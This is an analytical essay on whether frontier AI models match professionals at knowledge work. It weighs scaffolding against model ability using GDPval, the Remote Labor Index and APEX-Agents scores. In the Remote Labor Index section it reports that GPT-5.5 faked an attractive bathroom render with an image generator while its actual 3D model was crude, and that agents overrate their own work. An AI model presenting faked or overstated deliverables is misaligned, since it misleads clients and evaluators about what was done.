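# Do frontier AI models already match people at most knowledge work, and are scaffolding and specialisation what still holds them back?

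## What does the claim say, and what would count as a match?

Knowledge work is paid work whose product is information, such as a report, a financial model, a contract, a design or a program. Frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given date, can attempt all of these, and many people who build or sell AI believe that the models' abilities no longer limit what offices can do with them. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reported the view of Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, that the biggest AI story of 2026 was closing the gap between what the models can do and how people use them. A 2025 essay made a similar claim in its title, *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation*.

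The strong form of this view is that frontier models already match professionals at most knowledge work, and that any remaining gap comes from the software around the model and its poor fit to each profession, rather than from the model itself.

The claim has two parts, that models already match people at most knowledge work and that scaffolding and specialisation are what still hold them back, and either can be true without the other. An AI product might do worse than a human accountant on nearly every assignment only because nobody has built it a decent way to read ledgers. The shortfall would then come from the scaffolding, not the model. Or models might do most office work well and fail at the rest because they cannot learn from last month's mistakes, a problem that surrounding software could not fix.

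### The parts of an agent

Suppose a bank's credit analyst starts work on Monday and must give the credit committee a four-page memo by Thursday on whether to renew a loan to a small chain of bakeries. The analyst has three years of the chain's accounts, a lease, the spreadsheet from the last review and a long email thread with the owner.

A model on its own cannot start on knowledge work. The model is the trained network as its maker releases it, which takes in text and outputs text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) adds that a model has no memory between calls and can output a request to use a tool but needs other software to carry it out.

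That other software is the scaffold. It lists the files, puts the relevant pages into the model's input, runs the calculation specified in the model's output, and feeds the result back to the model. It repeats this loop until the memo is written or a limit is reached. Many writers call this software a "harness" instead. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) and "harness" for the loop that runs it, but says that usage is not settled. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two as synonyms.

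An agent is a model combined with a scaffold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as systems that plan, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent by its network's parameters and its scaffold, which jointly determine its behaviour. An agent's score therefore reflects both. If the bakery memo comes out badly, nobody can tell from the memo alone whether the model or the scaffold was at fault.

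Specialisation means adapting a model or agent to one profession, and the bank could do this in two ways. It could train the model further on thousands of old credit memos, which changes θ. Or it could leave the network unchanged and give the agent the bank's template, its checklist of loan conditions and a set of what Microsoft calls skills, which are structured directions for how one organisation does a particular piece of work. This changes only Σ. The claim doesn't distinguish between the two, but it should. If only further training closes the gap, then the gap was in the model as released.

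Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance. A model writes a better memo when it has tested instructions, plenty of computing time and a second pass over the figures than when it has only a one-line request. If the effort is weak, the model is under-elicited and its score understates what it can do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines a related term, "capability overhang", as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people capture from them.

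The phrase "base model" has two meanings. In popular writing, it means the released model without its scaffold, and this is the model the claim is about. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses the phrase roughly this way in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), where he imagines a base model that changes daily as it learns from its users' sessions. Researchers usually mean a network that has been trained to predict text but has not yet had the further training that makes it follow instructions. Given a request for a credit memo, such a network may simply continue with more requests.

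### What "match" and "most" can mean

Any comparison between AI and people depends on whether the unit of work is a task, a project or a job. A task is a single piece of work with given inputs and a result that a colleague can verify, such as checking whether the bakeries' cash flow covers the loan payments. Anthropic's rule for a good test task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The whole loan review is a project, with many tasks that depend on one another, one final product, and a client who may change the brief halfway. The job is what the bank pays for all year. It includes noticing that a file is missing, ringing the owner, deciding which of six reviews can wait, and remembering in October what went wrong in March.

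Success at individual tasks does not amount to success at a whole job. The economist Luis Garicano, in Business Today's *'White-collar jobs aren't going away...'* (2026), calls many white-collar jobs "messy" and argues that automating the tasks that can be automated falls far short of automating the job.

In the loosest sense, an agent matches people if its work is as good as theirs on average. To test this, experts might compare a memo by the agent with one by an analyst, without knowing which is which. The agent passes if its work wins or ties often enough. This is a fair test of the finished work, but a poor measure of how often the agent fails badly.

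Reliability is a stricter sense of "match". If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds on all k tries with probability p^k. In Anthropic's example, p is 75% and k is 3, so the result is about 42%. The chance of at least one success in the same three tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 98%. So a bank that orders three drafts of a memo and has someone competent pick the best will nearly always get a good one, but if it sends three memos to the committee unread, at least one will be bad more often than not.

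Real tasks vary in difficulty, which changes the chance of repeated success. Suppose an agent always passes half of its tasks and has a 50% chance of passing each attempt at the other half. Its mean success rate is still 75%, but it will now pass a randomly chosen task three times in a row about 56% of the time. The failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work, which helps an employer who knows which kinds they are.

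Whether AI matches a person also depends on how much time and computing it uses, and on how much work people must do to check the result. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells the developer Simon Willison's story of asking the model Fable to fix a small display bug. Fable used a great deal of time and computing to build a custom system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. The fix worked, but few employers would say Fable had matched a programmer. Cheap output can also need too much correction to be useful. A researcher at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, split one job into tasks and asked when AI would do each well enough for the researcher to use the result. An article drafted by Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, looked acceptable on the surface but had enough wrong with it that it was better to rewrite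 it from scratch.

The most demanding sense is doing the whole job, over months, to the standard of the person who holds it.

All of these also depend on which person the model is compared with. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in knowledge work, so comparing a model with the median worker will overstate what the model is worth. That seems right for research or deal-making, but it is less obvious for routine credit reviews, where a bank mainly wants to avoid serious mistakes.

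"Most" is just as ambiguous, because it could refer to tasks, hours or pay. Suppose the analyst's work divides into ten kinds of task and the agent handles seven of them. That is most of the tasks, but if those seven take up 12 hours of a 40-hour week, it is less than a third of the time. Measuring by pay can change the answer again. Suppose the bank employs 70 clerks at $40,000 a year and 30 senior lenders at $200,000, all working the same hours. If agents match the clerks but not the lenders, they cover 70% of the hours and about 32% of the pay.

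There is no agreed list of knowledge work to count from, either. Kevin Scott (2022), in *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means*, observed that people do cognitive work every day without having defined it precisely or worked out how to measure it. Forecasts also depend on the definition. When Patel asked the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu when AI would replace a remote worker, Besiroglu said it depended on whether the AI had to do "literally everything" or "most things". Erdil's answer of around 2045 was for literally everything. An optimist judging average quality on well-defined tasks and a sceptic judging whole jobs can both be right about the same agent.

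### Rival explanations of the gap

When the agent's bakery memo falls short of the analyst's, there are at least four places to look for the reason.

- The scaffold is poor. The engineer Addy Osmani, in *Agent Harness Engineering*, holds that a decent model in a great harness will beat a great model in a bad one.
- The model has not had the right training data. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic told Patel in May 2025 that current algorithms are enough to automate white-collar work, given enough of the right kinds of data.
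- The model lacks an ability that people have. Patel thinks the main one is learning on the job, and wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), after perhaps a hundred hours of building small AI tools, that it is genuinely hard to get humanlike labour out of the models.
- Organisations are slow to change. Microsoft attributes this view to the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who blames cautious IT governance and the urge to fit AI into existing structures.

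Osmani's explanation supports the claim directly. Douglas's supports it only if further training counts as specialisation, and Patel's contradicts it. Mollick also places the problem outside the model, but in management, where a better scaffold may not help much.

Context, meaning the local knowledge a piece of work depends on, is the hardest factor to classify. *Model intelligence is no longer the constraint for automation* argues that a model ten times smarter with the same limited context would probably do only a bit better. Its example is slides for a board meeting, which depend on the company's strategy, its cash position, the last meeting and the topics to avoid. Much of that information is in inboxes and people's heads. One reader's objection implies that models still lack intelligence. People also get vague instructions, the reader said, but they fill in what is missing and improve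 with feedback, while models often still fall short after several rounds of it.

When an agent writes a bad memo and someone says they would have known better, the argument is hard to settle in the abstract. It would help to have a competent outsider work from the same folder and brief as a control. If the outsider's memo is also bad, the folder lacked something, but if the outsider asks two questions and then writes a good memo, the agent lacked something.

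Testing the scaffolding explanation requires a different experiment, which runs several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. If a new scaffold greatly improves the results and a new model barely improves them, Osmani is right about those tasks. If a new model succeeds where repeated redesigns of the scaffold had failed, the old model was the obstacle. The two effects may also be hard to separate, because a strong model can need a good scaffold before it performs better than a weak one.

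The claim is that, with some scaffold, today's model would match the professional. Another failure can't refute this, because someone can always propose a better scaffold. The claim needs a limit on how much help is allowed, because a scaffold that spells out every step and judgement of the bakery review already contains most of the analyst's work.

To test the role of training data, researchers could train a model on credit memos and measure its gains on both credit memos and insurance claims. If it improved only on credit memos, that would suggest that each profession needs its own data, as Douglas's view allows. To test for learning on the job, they could correct the agent's memos as a manager would and compare the hundredth with the first. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Douglas expected a satisfying solution to this problem in 2026, but in August Patel was still writing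 about a solution as something to come.

Slow adoption is the weakest evidence, because either cautious employers or inadequate agents could explain it. Patel calls the appeal to slow adoption "cope" because companies hire strangers all the time, and an AI that really worked like a person would be easier to take on than a new employee. The analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, is also suspicious of OpenAI's talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them. Patel proposes revenue as a measure. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms should be willing to spend trillions on models that could do the same work. Revenue is a reasonable but rough check on the most ambitious versions of the claim, since an agent that replaces a $500 memo for $5 adds only $5 in revenue. It would be more informative to give an agent the files, permissions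 and access to colleagues that a new hire gets, and see how much of the gap remains.

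## Do models match professionals on fully specified tasks?

The best evidence that models match professionals on fully specified tasks comes from GDPval, a test that OpenAI released in September 2025. Someone from the relevant occupation judges an agent's work against an experienced professional's work on the same brief. OpenAI took the occupations from the sectors that contribute most to gross domestic product (GDP), which gives the test its name.

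### How GDPval works

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every task in an occupation as digital or not, and counted the occupation as mostly digital if the digital share was at least 60%. The resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges and police supervisors. For a nurse, the test covers written work such as a care plan.

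The task writers needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer turned work from their own career into a request, often with reference files, and produced the finished work. They wrote 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and each went through an average of five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper's scores come from those. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, though half of the public ones take five hours or less and the longest takes 100.

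One public task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces in full, is for the audio technician of a touring band. The band's management needs a one-page plan of the stage to send to each venue. The prompt describes five musicians and what each of them needs:

- Two singers use in-ear monitors, which need a split from their microphone cables, but they also like to hear themselves through the loudspeakers at their feet.
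- The drummer sings too, doesn't use in-ear monitors, and needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position.
- The guitarist doesn't sing but wants a loudspeaker that plays the guitar back.
- The bass player wants a microphone for banter and also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box.

The plan must be a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for all the equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The floor loudspeakers must run counterclockwise from stage right.

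The agent works from this text alone and submits a PDF. A grader from the same occupation opens the request and two unlabelled PDFs, one from the agent and one from the technician who wrote the task. A careful grader would notice if the accordion's box was missing or the loudspeakers ran clockwise, and would see which page a stagehand could read more quickly. The grader rates the agent's version as better than, as good as or worse than the technician's and writes down why. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

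In the original study, each model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine verdicts per task. If four verdicts favoured the agent, four favoured the technician and one was a tie, the agent's win-or-tie rate on the stage plan would be five out of nine, or 56%. The headline score averages this rate over all the tasks.

### The scores so far

In September 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons when used through Anthropic's web app. By February 2026 the top score was 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). OpenAI then reported 83.0% for GPT‑5.4 in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*.

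The newest official figures, from April 2026, are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026): 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment with reasoning effort set very high.

Small differences between the top scores mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly below GPT-5.5, although it costs six times as much per token. With 220 tasks, the standard error on a score of 85% could be as large as √(0.85 × 0.15 / 220), or 2.4 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap.

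OpenAI's later launch tables dropped the comparison with people. *GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, listed GDPval-AA instead, which only ranks models against each other. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch page, listed neither. Today's best models would probably beat 84.9%, but there is little room above that. Brand and Burnham already considered GDPval the closest to saturation of the three benchmarks they reviewed.

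### Why wins and ties need separate figures

On GDPval, a win-or-tie rate of 50% means parity with human experts only if there are no ties, although charts often draw the parity line there. Suppose an agent and a professional are equally good, and graders call a tie in a share t of comparisons. Each wins half of the remaining comparisons, so the agent's win-or-tie rate is (1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2, which reaches 100% if every comparison is a tie. GPT-5.2 tied 21% of the time, and at that rate parity is 60.5%.

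Separating wins from ties also changes how models compare. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 won 50% of its comparisons and tied 21%, while GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% and tied 14%. GPT-5.2 Pro leads by 3 points on wins and ties combined, but by 10 points on wins alone. Excluding ties, GPT-5.2 won 63% and GPT-5.2 Pro won 70%, so both were clearly past parity. Claude Opus 4.1 fell short of parity, because graders preferred the professional's work 52.4% of the time.

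OpenAI's April table combines wins and ties, but it shows that GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons. The model would be equal to the professionals only if about 70% of its comparisons were ties, which is very unlikely given the earlier splits between wins and ties. Graders now seem to prefer the best models' work on these tasks by a wide margin.

Brand and Burnham, however, find the combined figure more informative, because some tasks may leave little room to improve on the human's version. If a price quotation is already correct and complete, an agent can at best tie with it.

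### What the graders responded to

Scores in the original study depended heavily on the file format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 had a win rate of 22% on plain text.

This seems odd, since text is what these models produce most naturally. One possible explanation is that appearance strongly affects the grades. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 was especially good at document formatting and slide layout, which plain-text answers lack. But they point out that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work, so those tasks may be harder. Giving graders the same content in plain and formatted versions would distinguish between the two explanations.

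Polish has some value, because clients pay for readable slides. But the credit committee needs the cash flow figure in its bakery memo to be right more than it needs the memo to look good. Brand and Burnham raise a similar worry, saying that little is known about what OpenAI did to make graders judge as a paying customer would, rather than by surface features.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind either. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

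Graders also disagreed a good deal. Patwardhan and colleagues score a model's loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and define agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71%, whereas two graders choosing between "better" and "worse" by coin toss would reach 50%. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, though an average over hundreds is much stronger. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the human experts 66% of the time and did worse on OpenAI's own stronger models, so the company does not replace the experts with it.

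When other experts reviewed the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of their ratings, they preferred GPT-5's version after all. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. GPT-5 lost about three comparisons in five, so something like one in six of its deliverables was unfit for use and one in fifty was catastrophic. The experts reviewed only GPT-5's losses, so there is no comparable failure rate for the professionals.

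Some of GPT-5's failures were easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the agent to turn each page into an image, look at it, and repair anything blank, overlapping or cut off before submitting. The agent then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with bad formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by 5 percentage points. OpenAI also improved the scaffold by letting the agent fetch web pages and having GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

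This modestly supports the scaffolding half of the claim. GPT-5 could already look at its own pages, but in most runs it didn't until the prompt told it to. The 5-point gain is still small compared with the difference between model generations. GPT-5's win rate in the paper was 39.0%, and GPT-5.5 reached 84.9% the following spring, although its scaffold may also have improved.

### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA, run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is easy to confuse with GDPval because it uses the same public tasks. Every model works in the same scaffold, Stirrup, which provides web browsing and a command line. A judge then compares two models' deliverables without being told which model made which. Brand and Burnham noted in February 2026 that the judge was an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro.

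The results become Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On the usual scale, a player d points ahead should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. In version 2.1, Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. With a 266-point lead, Claude Opus 5.5 should score about 82% against DeepSeek. The top three are too close to rank, since each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points either way.

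These ratings don't show whether any model matches a person, because the comparisons include no human work. If every model improved or worsened by the same amount, the ratings would stay the same. The scale is anchored to another model, so 1600 is not a human standard.

GDPval-AA offers some indirect evidence. OpenAI's July table gives ratings of 1,747.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,493.7 for GPT-5.5, which imply that Sol should score about 81% against GPT-5.5. Human experts had rated GPT-5.5's work at least as good as professionals' 84.9% of the time, so Sol is probably further ahead of the professionals on the same tasks. This inference assumes that GDPval-AA's judgments match those of human experts, and OpenAI's experience with its own automated grader is a reason for caution.

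### Does a preferred document mean a matched professional?

In some ways GDPval is a hard test for the models. The professionals they are compared with were experienced and had passed a strict selection process, and each wrote the brief for their own task, so they knew exactly what it meant. People in the field rated the public set of tasks 4.5 out of 5 on average for how well it represents their work. There is strong evidence that the best models match professionals on tasks of up to about a day's work when the brief is clear and everything needed is attached.

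But graders judge a document before anyone has used it, and some errors come out later, when a contractor builds from the drawing or a court reads the brief. Graders cited factual errors in only 2% to 3.5% of the models' samples, much less often than they cited missed instructions. Factual errors may have been rare, or they may have been harder to spot in the time available.

A model can do well on average and still be unreliable, so someone has to check each piece of work. The paper estimates that this checking removes most of the apparent time saving.

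The tasks also cover only part of each job. The public set includes 208 of the 1,470 tasks in the US government's occupational database. OpenAI left out work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. In the original results, models did best on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. Models score much lower on benchmarks with longer projects or messier files.

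Some tasks may also have become easier with time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has now passed. One is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

Patwardhan and colleagues themselves state the limits that matter most for the claim. The agent gets a single prompt containing all the context, cannot ask anyone a question, and gets no feedback to use in a second draft. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. Similarly, the audio technician on a real tour has to find out that the drummer doesn't use in-ear monitors and that the bass player likes to chat to the audience, but the GDPval prompt supplies both facts. An example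 on Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* poster supplies even more. It asks a golf club's concierge to write a procedure for taking reservations, and attaches one file with the steps and another with the screenshots.

In one experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may cope better, but their high scores are for the full prompts.

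## Can agents finish whole freelance projects?

GDPval's tasks are about a day's work on average. Whole projects sold on freelance marketplaces often take longer, and each has a brief, a price and a finished product. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from such projects and released it in October 2025. At first, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By November 2026, the best agent completed 41.3%.

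### How the index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects in 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace. The team recruited 358 experienced freelancers, who had done an average of 89 jobs each, and paid them about $41 per sample of past work. Most of the projects had a paying client, but the team commissioned a few and found others elsewhere online.

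Freelancers reported that their projects took 28.9 hours and cost $633 on average, and were worth $143,991 in total. A few very large projects raise these averages. The medians were 11.5 hours and $200, while the maximums were 450 hours and $22,500. Freelancers may misremember their hours, but Brand and Burnham find the reports fairly believable because the reported hours rise with pay.

The team keeps 230 projects private to keep them out of models' training data. The most expensive of the ten public ones is an apartment redesign that took 22 hours. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and extra measurements. They want three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views, a sheet of finishes and the 3D source file. They also want six furniture layouts, with dimensions in feet and inches although the original plan is metric.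 The designer must then choose one layout and draw plans for its lighting, electrical outlets, floor finishes and toilet installation, and cleanly trace the original plan for use in architects' software.

These files have to agree with each other. If the toilet is on one wall in the installation plan and on another in the 3D model, the client can't give the package to a builder.

An agent gets the brief and the files, is told not to ask questions, and submits its own folder. Three evaluators open the files in a web viewer and compare the agent's version with the freelancer's. Each one decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work, and rates it as falling short of the freelancer's, as good, or better. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

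Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators judge each project as a whole because, in early trials, a design could meet every item on a detailed rubric and still look unprofessional. Evaluators overlook minor flaws that the freelancer's version also has, but they can fail a project as soon as they find one critical error. At launch, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The team also re-examined every pass, and two of the paper's authors judged agents' work on 50 random projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. These checks are more convincing, but a sample of 50 is small. It is compatible with evaluators wrongly failing up to 5.8% of the work, so the true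 pass rate at launch could have been several points above 2.5%.

AI judges have been too generous to replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, describes an AI judge tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. On the apartment project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the bathroom, but its actual 3D model was a crude shape without textures. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software.

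The index has no measured human score to compare with the agents' scores. The team kept only projects where the freelancer's version was good enough for a client to accept, and didn't report how other freelancers would do with the same briefs. Some of them would presumably fail, so an agent could match a typical freelancer without scoring 100%.

### The scores so far

The first three scores below come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the last comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The number of projects is the automation rate multiplied by 240.

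| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects | Who published it | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Manus's own |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Claude Cowork |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Claude Code with desktop control and an AI critic |
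| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic | Left to the model's system card |

Manus, a general-purpose agent product, did best at launch, completing 2.5% of the projects, while the other agents completed 0.8% to 2.1%. Manus's successes were mostly small jobs. Scale AI calculated that it would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991, or 1.2%. Across all the agents, successes included making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos, and creating interactive charts.

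The rise to 4.17% by February 2026 was only four more projects, which could easily be luck, but July's increase was too large for that. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported Fable 5's first published score as 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that were ready to evaluate when the US government restricted access to the model. The Center for AI Safety later revised the figure to 15.8%. It also published three examples of Fable 5's work (the apartment, an engagement ring and an animated advertisement for a tree surgeon) and judged that a client would not have accepted any of them as finished. The ring looked much better than earlier agents' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

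Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November alongside the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The announcement's comparison table lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8% and the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 17.9%. With 240 projects, the standard error on Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain its lead.

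### Better models or better setups?

The early setup handicapped the models in several ways. Some models worked in OpenHands, a command-line scaffold, with extra tools for generating images, speech and video. Others controlled a Linux desktop through a scaffold that Scale AI built. According to Brand and Burnham, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. The OpenHands instructions also steered agents towards making video with Google's Veo 3, which often garbled on-screen text.

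Money was not the constraint. The limit was $30 per project, but agents spent $2.34 on average.

The team installed more programs and lengthened the time limit considerably before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects (3.75%). Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation, had completed five in the old setup, so a better setup and a stronger model together added four. The gain should have been large if time and software had been the main problem. This is fairly good evidence that something else mainly held back the models of late 2025, although the new setup was still far from a professional designer's workstation.

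Other scaffold changes also made little difference at that level. GPT-5 completed four projects from the command line and two from the desktop. Three successive versions of Manus completed six, six and seven.

By July the team had changed much more:

- Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the two companies' own coding agents, with added control of a desktop.
- The desktop had more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound.
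- Each project could take up to 24 hours and use a powerful graphics processor.
- A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out.
- The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

The Center for AI Safety found that the critic improved results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but it gave no figure for the gain.

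The July scores give a rough split between gains from newer models and gains from a better setup. Opus 4.6 had completed ten projects in Claude Cowork, and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the new setup, so both the model and the setup contributed to that gain. Fable 5 then completed 38 in the same scaffold as Opus 4.8, so 18 of the 28 projects gained since February came from changing the model, though with a larger budget.

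This division could still understate the setup's importance, since Fable 5 may have benefited from tools and time that would not have helped a weaker model. Running Fable 5 in the old one-hour setup would show how much it depended on them.

The November jump seems even more likely to have come from the model. Fable 5.2 completed about 56 more projects than Fable 5.1 in the same table. Extra effort doesn't explain this, because Fable 5.2 ran at its "high" setting while the other models ran at their highest available. Fable 5.2 was also cheaper per token, so a fixed budget would have bought about 25% more output, but that seems far too little to more than double the score. Unless Anthropic used very different scaffolds for its own two models, most of the gain came from the model. So far, then, results on this kind of work count against the view that scaffolding was the main thing missing.

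### What kind of work the index covers

The evaluators have to inspect everything in a web viewer, so the index favours work that people can look at or listen to. Much of it is video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games, audio and architecture. It includes some office work, such as data analysis, market research, presentations and contract law, but no accounting, financial planning, recruitment, customer support or project management. It also has no obvious place for work like the credit analyst's bakery memo.

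Some of these exclusions make agents look worse than they are. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and most legal work because of personal data. Other exclusions favour the agents, since the index has no projects that depend on talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the result works, as search-engine marketing does.

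Whether agents succeed depends more on the type of work than on its length. In the July results, their success rates did not fall as the human hours rose, and if anything rose slightly. The July models could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. Transcribing music can be beyond an agent even when a skilled person could do it quickly. The long hours in the index also partly reflect the multimedia work in it. Brand and Burnham looked at the public projects and concluded that many of the hours go on fiddly details. The earbuds project, which required a 3D model and five short product animations, took 60 hours.

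Fable 5.2's other results suggest that its jump on the Remote Labor Index doesn't extend evenly to office work. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called that jump large and important, but reported much smaller gains elsewhere. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, the best Claude score with tools rose from 65% to 83%. On a benchmark of legal work it rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%, and Opus 5.5 stayed ahead of Fable 5.2 on GDPval-AA. This pattern would fit an improvement in visual and 3D work, which would raise scores on the Remote Labor Index much more than on tests built around documents.

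The projects are also tidier than most office work. Each comes with only the files it needs, and the team checked that the brief contained enough information to finish the job. Brand and Burnham think this is reasonably realistic for freelancers, who usually know little about a client's business beyond the brief. Employees more often have to work out which of several hundred files matter and which are out of date.

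## Can agents work in offices where they must find the information themselves?

Agents do much worse on tests that scatter the information across many files than on GDPval, where the prompt supplies it. Several research groups and companies released such tests in 2026. In the first results from five of these tests, the best agents scored between 3% and 24%. Most of these scores counted only work that met the full standard, though agents often met around half of the separate requirements.

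### Short questions in a crowded folder

In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The researchers work for Mercor, a company that sells training data made by a network of experts. To create realistic files, they assigned professionals to teams in roles such as partner and associate, and had each team spend five to ten days on a project while another expert played the customer. They then tested the agents in a workspace containing the emails, spreadsheets, research and slide decks from these projects.

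The 33 workplaces contain an average of 166 files each. The agent can use nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets, but it can't search the web.

Experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession. Most are short. For 422 of them the agent only has to send a written reply, and other experts who redid 96 of the tasks from scratch took 1.37 hours on average. One of the simplest is to work out a listed company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price implied by the team's valuation model and the diluted earnings per share from the annual accounts of a given date. The division is trivial, but the agent has to find the right model and use the implied price instead of the market price, and diluted earnings instead of basic ones. If it gets any of these wrong, the answer will still look plausible.

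Each task has about four criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, decides whether the agent has met each one. It agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the criteria they checked. Every model worked in the same simple scaffold, a loop that alternates between reasoning and using a tool, for up to 250 steps.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the judge, did best on APEX-Agents, passing 24.0% of the tasks to GPT-5.2's 23.0%. It didn't seem to favour its own work, though the check was small. GPT-5.2 had won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval, where tasks take about five times as long, so task length doesn't explain why APEX-Agents is hard.

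Searching may not explain the whole difference either, because the two tests count success differently. A cleaner comparison would give agents the same 480 tasks with only the files each task needs, and measure how much the pass rate rises.

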